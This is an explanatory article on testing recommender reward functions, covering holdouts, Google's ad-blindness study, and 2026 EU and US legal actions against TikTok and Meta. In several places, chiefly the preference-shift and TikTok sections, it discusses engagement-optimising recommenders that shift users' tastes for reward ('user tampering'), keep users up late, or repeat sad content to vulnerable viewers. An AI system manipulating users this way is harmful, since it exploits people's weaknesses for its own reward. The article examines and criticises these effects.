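Later studies mostly found that recommendations played a small part. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* cites research on 915 users, of whom 9.2% had watched a video from an extreme channel. Less than 1% of the recommendations that users followed led to such a channel. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), which uses data from 2020, found that viewers of extremist channels were largely people who already held resentful views and sought the videos out. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Ledwich and Zaitsev, which found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe content.

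This is fairly strong evidence that YouTube was not leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist videos in 2020. It is weaker evidence about the system Tufekci criticised two years earlier. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* also objects that browsing histories can't separate the algorithm's influence from the user's own choices. For example, someone who reaches an extreme channel through a subscription may have first discovered it through a recommendation.

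Researchers can isolate the algorithm with "sock puppets", automated accounts that watch chosen videos and record what YouTube recommends next. But a sock puppet has no tastes to change, so it can show only what the system would offer someone with a given history. Studies of extremism also miss most other preference shifts, such as a growing taste for short clips over documentaries. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for all three ideas as mixed, partly because almost every paper seems to define them differently.

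In the seven-week experiment on X, switching on the algorithm shifted users' political views. This is better evidence that a recommender can change people, but the experiment did not test whether the system gained any reward from the change, as it would in user tampering.

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how hard it is to recognise a preference shift in a live system. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign meant to help people sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

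Luo and colleagues attribute this to the system discovering tastes that people already had. It had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign supplied that data, and the system went on recommending similar videos. Based on which users responded most and how they reacted to different kinds of content, the researchers argue that the pattern does not fit persuasion or novelty alone. But a new taste for celebrities, created by seeing the videos, would also have led to more clicks, more celebrity videos and more use. And even if users already had the taste, the system had learned to keep them up later.

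A platform could test for preference shifts more directly by randomly assigning users to a short-sighted or a far-sighted policy for several months, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items for a week. If the groups chose differently, the policies had probably given them different tastes, or at least made them familiar with different things. The platform would still have to ask users whether they were glad of the change, and their answers would reflect the tastes it had given them.

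## Testing a reward function and meeting legal duties

Long comparisons between groups of users can expose preference shifts and most other faults in a reward function, if the company measures the right outcomes for the relevant users. Some checks only require extra measurements in an ordinary A/B test, while others take months. These checks now also matter legally, because regulators and courts have begun to ask what companies knew about the effects of their recommenders.

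### A measure outside the reward

Training pushes a system to raise its reward, so a higher reward in a live test shows little more than that the training worked. The designer also needs at least one measure that isn't part of the reward. Google, for example, judged its satisfaction reward partly with a separate model and partly by dislikes and dismissals.

A measure can look independent when it isn't. Meta publishes reports on how much content breaks its rules. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that these reports reflect what Meta can detect, not how common the problems are. A designer can easily make the same mistake of counting only what is detected. If the reward penalises posts that a classifier flags as abusive, the number of flagged posts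 will fall even if the system has switched to abuse that the classifier misses. Asking a random sample of users what they saw would show whether they were seeing less abuse.

The team should decide before the test how large a fall in the independent measure it will accept, then collect enough data to detect a fall of that size. Suppose 60% of surveyed users are satisfied and the team wants to detect a fall of one percentage point. The usual rule of thumb for sample size gives 16 × 0.24/0.01², or 38,400 answers per arm. At Kuaishou's rate of about one answer per 10,000 views, each arm needs 384 million views, or about 550,000 users watching 100 videos a day for a week. A large platform can manage this, but a small one may have to pay people to answer.

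With only 1,000 answers per arm, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points. The team might then report "no significant change in satisfaction" when satisfaction had fallen by four points.

### Averages and subgroups

An average can improve while some users do much worse, as Pinterest found when its first penalty for quick exits drove away occasional users. The heaviest users need particular attention. If people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app, a 1% rise could mean 36 more seconds for everyone, or 30 more minutes for the 2% who already use it most. The team should therefore also track figures such as the share of users who spend more than three hours a day on the app or use it after midnight.

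Meta's own figures, which came out in the New Mexico case, show how large such groups can be. An internal presentation from August 2022 reported that 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used the app at times likely to displace sleep. Among New Mexico teenagers on Facebook, the heaviest 1% of users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it.

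The team should define its groups by what people did before the test. If the new version turns some moderate users into heavy ones, the people who are heavy users during the test will be a different mix in each arm, and comparing them will be misleading. The team should choose only a few groups, and do so in advance. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change even if the new version has no effect. A surprising result in a group the team didn't choose in advance is a reason to run another test.

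Measuring effects on small groups also takes large experiments. If a group makes up 5% of users, a test must be 20 times as large to measure an effect on that group as precisely as on the whole population. A company that looks for harm to a minority can therefore still miss it.

### A group that stays on the old system

A holdout is a group of users from whom a company withholds its changes for a long time. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout to measure their combined longer-term effect.

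The combined effect can be much smaller than the individual tests suggest. Suppose a team launches ten changes in a year, each of which raised visits by 0.3% in its own test. Together they should raise visits by about 3%, but the holdout might show a gain of only 1%. Some of the changes probably did well in their tests by chance. Others may have worked in the same way as earlier changes and so added little, and some gains may have faded as the novelty wore off. A holdout can also reveal harm that develops slowly, as it did at Pandora.

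The company has to keep counting people who leave. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 users, of whom 600 are satisfied, and the new system drives away 200 of the dissatisfied ones. A survey of the remaining 800 would show 75% satisfaction, compared with 60% in the holdout. Dividing by the original 1,000 instead gives 60% in both groups, which shows that the new system did not increase the number of satisfied users.

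A test of a new reward function should keep the old reward for a holdout group of users but continue to retrain that group's model. A model frozen in January would have no data on songs released in June, so it would perform worse than almost any up-to-date model, whatever reward either used. Even with retraining, the new system can still affect the holdout group if the old-reward model learns from logs that the new system helped produce, or if creators change what they make to suit the majority of users, who get the new system.

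A long holdout also raises an ethical concern, because some people go without improvements for months. The company can limit this by keeping the group small and periodically replacing its members, but the group must be large enough to reveal the harms that matter.

### Google's study of ad blindness

Holdouts show that outcomes differ after several months, but not whether they differ because the system is showing people something different today or because people have learned to behave differently. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a method developed at Google to separate these effects for adverts on search pages. It distinguishes the short-term effect, which appears during an experiment, from the final effect once users have changed their behaviour in response. With adverts, users may develop "blindness", becoming less willing to click, or "sightedness", becoming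 more willing.

A long A/B test alone could not measure this change reliably. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that learned effects are often much smaller than the immediate effect of showing different adverts. The immediate effect also drifts with the seasons and other changes to the system, and even a small drift can hide the learned effect. The researchers tried to adjust for the drift statistically and found this basically impossible.

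They instead changed the experiment to have three stages. First, both groups received the normal system, A, to check that the groups were alike. One group then received the new system, B, for about three months. Finally, both groups received A again. Since both were getting the same treatment in this last stage, the "post-period", any difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had experienced before.

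The drawback is that researchers find out nothing until the test is over. The Google team therefore added a group that received B for only one day. Each day, the team drew a new random set of cookies (files that let a website recognise a browser) from a large pool that otherwise always received A. These users saw the same system that day as the long-term B group, but were used to A. Comparing the two groups let the team measure users' learning while the test was running.

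In an invented example, system A shows 100 adverts per 100 searches and system B shows 110. At first, people click on 5% of the adverts under either system, but after three months of B they click on only 4.4%.

| Comparison | Past three months | Today | Difference in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term B group with long-term A group | B against A | B against A | −3.2% |
| One-day B group with long-term A group | A for both | B against A | +10% |
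| Long-term B group with one-day B group | B against A | B for both | −12% |
| Long-term groups in the post-period | B against A | A for both | −12% |

The extra adverts raise clicks by 10%, but the learned effect reduces them by 12%, so clicks fall by 3.2% overall (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

In tests of ten changes to the adverts, Hohnhold and colleagues found that users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

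learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the final effect and τ (tau) sets how quickly people learn. The ten curves had different values of L, but a single τ fitted them all reasonably well. In the example, the figures are consistent with an L of −15% and a τ of 56 days. On day 14, the learned effect would be only −3.3%, and B would still get about 6% more clicks than A. B would fall behind after about seven weeks. A company that ran a two-week test would launch B and eventually lose 6.5% of its clicks.

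Each long study produced a single data point, so the researchers also built models to predict the learned effect from the quality of the adverts. Standard checks could overstate the models' accuracy because there were so few studies and some tested similar changes. Simple models worked best. They predicted the results of many changes to adverts, but changes to page design were much harder to predict.

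In 2011, Google used this work to change its formula for ranking adverts so that it accounted for the long-term effect of showing each one, which gave more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for both users and the business, but give no figures. They conclude that the belief that "more ads equals more money" is misguided in the long run.

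That conclusion may not apply to every service. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, say that engagement and revenue on a feed are often conflicting goals. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of adverts for some of them. This increased those users' time on the platform by only 6%. Where people respond so weakly, a company may earn more by showing more adverts, even over several years. Time spent is also a poor measure of annoyance if removing most adverts hardly changes it.

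The method is harder to apply to a recommender. The adverts on a search page depend largely on what the person has just searched for, but a recommender chooses items based on the person's history. Two groups who return to the same system after months on different ones will therefore see different items, and a difference in their behaviour may come from the system's data about them rather than from anything they have learned. The researchers gave this explanation for the lasting effect of the sleep campaign described earlier. A designer can separate these two causes by showing both groups the same random items for a while, or by having the recommender use only their histories from before the test.

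A learned effect shows that people changed but not whether the change was good for them, so the company still has to ask them.

### What short tests, simulators and audits miss

Short A/B tests miss slow learning and anything outside the group being compared. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that an experiment that randomises users can't measure how advertisers or publishers will respond. It can't measure how video creators will respond either. A company can partly address this by changing the reward for a whole country or language and comparing it with similar ones, although it will have far fewer units to compare and they will differ in other ways.

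Simulators can cover years of use in an afternoon without affecting real users, but they reproduce only the behaviour their builders put in. This makes them better for finding faults in a reward function than for approving one. A designer can add simulated users who keep watching videos they regret, and reject any reward that serves them badly. If a reward passes this check, it is ready only for a cautious live test.

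Outside auditors, by contrast, observe real systems but usually see only their output, not the reward that produced it. They also have small samples. With 1,000 people in each group, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is about 0.13 standard deviations. For a service with 90% monthly retention, that means a fall to about 86%, whereas Netflix and Pinterest care about changes of 0.1%. An audit that finds no effect may therefore have missed one that would matter across hundreds of millions of users. Auditors with access to internal data can do much more, and such access increasingly depends on the law.

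### European duties to assess and reduce risks

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating the reward itself. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the serious risks from their services, including harm to minors, public health, elections, and people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must consider how the recommender's design contributes to these risks. Companies must carry it out at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks.

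Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks, which may include testing and adapting recommender systems. Neither article forbids optimising for engagement or prescribes another target, so a company may choose its own reward. But it must find out what the reward does and respond if the risks are serious. Another article requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that is not based on profiling the user.

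The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has applied them to TikTok twice in 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

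The second of these signs conflicts with retention rewards like Kuaishou's, which favour short, frequent visits. A company that wants to use such a reward in Europe should at least check whether users are glad of the extra visits.

The Commission also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting its recommender. Of these changes, only adapting the recommender might affect the reward.

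The finding of 6 November concerns the recommender more directly. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it TikTok shows them. The Commission considers this harmful when the repeated videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. A reward based on engagement would produce this pattern, because if someone who feels low watches sad videos to the end, the system learns to show more of them.

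TikTok could address the problem without changing its reward, for example by using the re-ranking stage to limit how many videos on a sensitive subject appear in a row. But the system would still predict that sad videos were the best choice for that user, and would show as many as the limit allowed. Lowering the reward for such videos, or training on whether people were glad to have seen them, would address the cause. Either approach needs a reliable way to recognise harmful videos, which is difficult because the same video about depression may harm one person and support another.

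Neither finding is final. Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its owner's global annual turnover, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026).

### American verdicts and the limits on court orders

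American courts have mostly dealt with the same products through claims for damages. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who said she had used their apps compulsively since childhood. Her case concerned the apps' design rather than particular posts, partly because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users publish. Such a verdict gives companies a financial reason to change their designs, but doesn't specify which reward to use.

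The New Mexico case examined ranking in more detail. That month, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. A judge then considered whether the platforms were a public nuisance, and in August he found that they had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He acknowledged that other companies shared responsibility and that many other factors affect mental health.

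The judge found that Meta used recommendation algorithms that maximise engagement for all users, including teenagers. He also quoted a 2023 internal presentation, which stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could instead include well-being goals in its optimisation, ask users more often what they value, and measure value over the long run. He said that Meta's common practice was to run very short experiments.

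The judge nevertheless ordered none of those changes. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* lists other measures, including warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. This averages three hours a day, but a monthly limit would still allow very long sessions on some days. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

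News From The States reports that the judge repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech as reasons he could not order changes to the algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he held that Section 230 did not block the state's nuisance claim itself. An American court may therefore be able to hold a company responsible for the effects of its ranking without being able to order a different one.

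It is still unclear how far the First Amendment protects an engagement reward. In 2024, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about what content to include in a feed as expression. But it did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to user behavior, without applying the platform's own standards. A company that ranks only by predicted clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also rewards credible news or civil discussion.

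### California's limits on personalised feeds

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed by its inputs, so with some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device.

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it stand, including the rule on feeds, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court rejected the challenge to the feed rule as a whole but did not rule out challenges by individual companies over their own feeds. It found it too early to rule on the duty to check users' ages because that duty does not begin until January 2027.

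SB 976 limits how a platform may use a reward but doesn't change the reward itself. A platform could still show every teenager the posts that get the most clicks overall, since that ranking uses no data about the individual. But it would generally need a parent's consent to rank posts by how satisfied a particular teenager is likely to be, because that prediction relies on the teenager's data. The law is therefore a fairly blunt response to engagement rewards. It prevents a system from exploiting one person's weaknesses, but it also discourages the use of that person's survey answers.

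### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general went to trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August 2026, accusing the company of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers. Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, before a verdict, and admitted no wrongdoing. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that the judge approved the agreement within hours.

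Meta will pay about $12 billion, plus roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). By default, Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift these limits. If the rival companies accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers and offer them a feed that isn't personalised.

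Default limits are likely to have more effect than optional tools. The states said that very few teenagers had used "Take a Break", an earlier Instagram feature that encouraged them to close the app. Few may use the optional feed either, so the ordinary reward will probably still determine what most teenagers see. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports critics' objection that the agreement left infinite scroll and the default algorithms in place.

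A firm time limit can still change how much reward a system can get. Under a two-hour limit, more compulsive videos can't lengthen the session of a teenager who would otherwise watch for three hours. But the system can still gain by getting a teenager who usually watches for 40 minutes to watch for 80. The limit also makes testing harder, because time spent can't rise among users who reach it. The company would have to look at other signs, such as how soon those users reach the limit or how often they ask a parent to lift it.

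The settlement also provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. That access could overcome the main weakness of outside audits, but the auditor's job is to check whether Meta complies with the agreement, not whether it has chosen a good reward. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

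Careful testing can create legal risk in the United States. Much of the evidence against Meta in New Mexico came from its own research, including the presentation on late-night use, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to investigate such questions. European law instead encourages companies to investigate, since one of the Commission's complaints against TikTok is that it disregarded night-time use by minors when assessing its risks.
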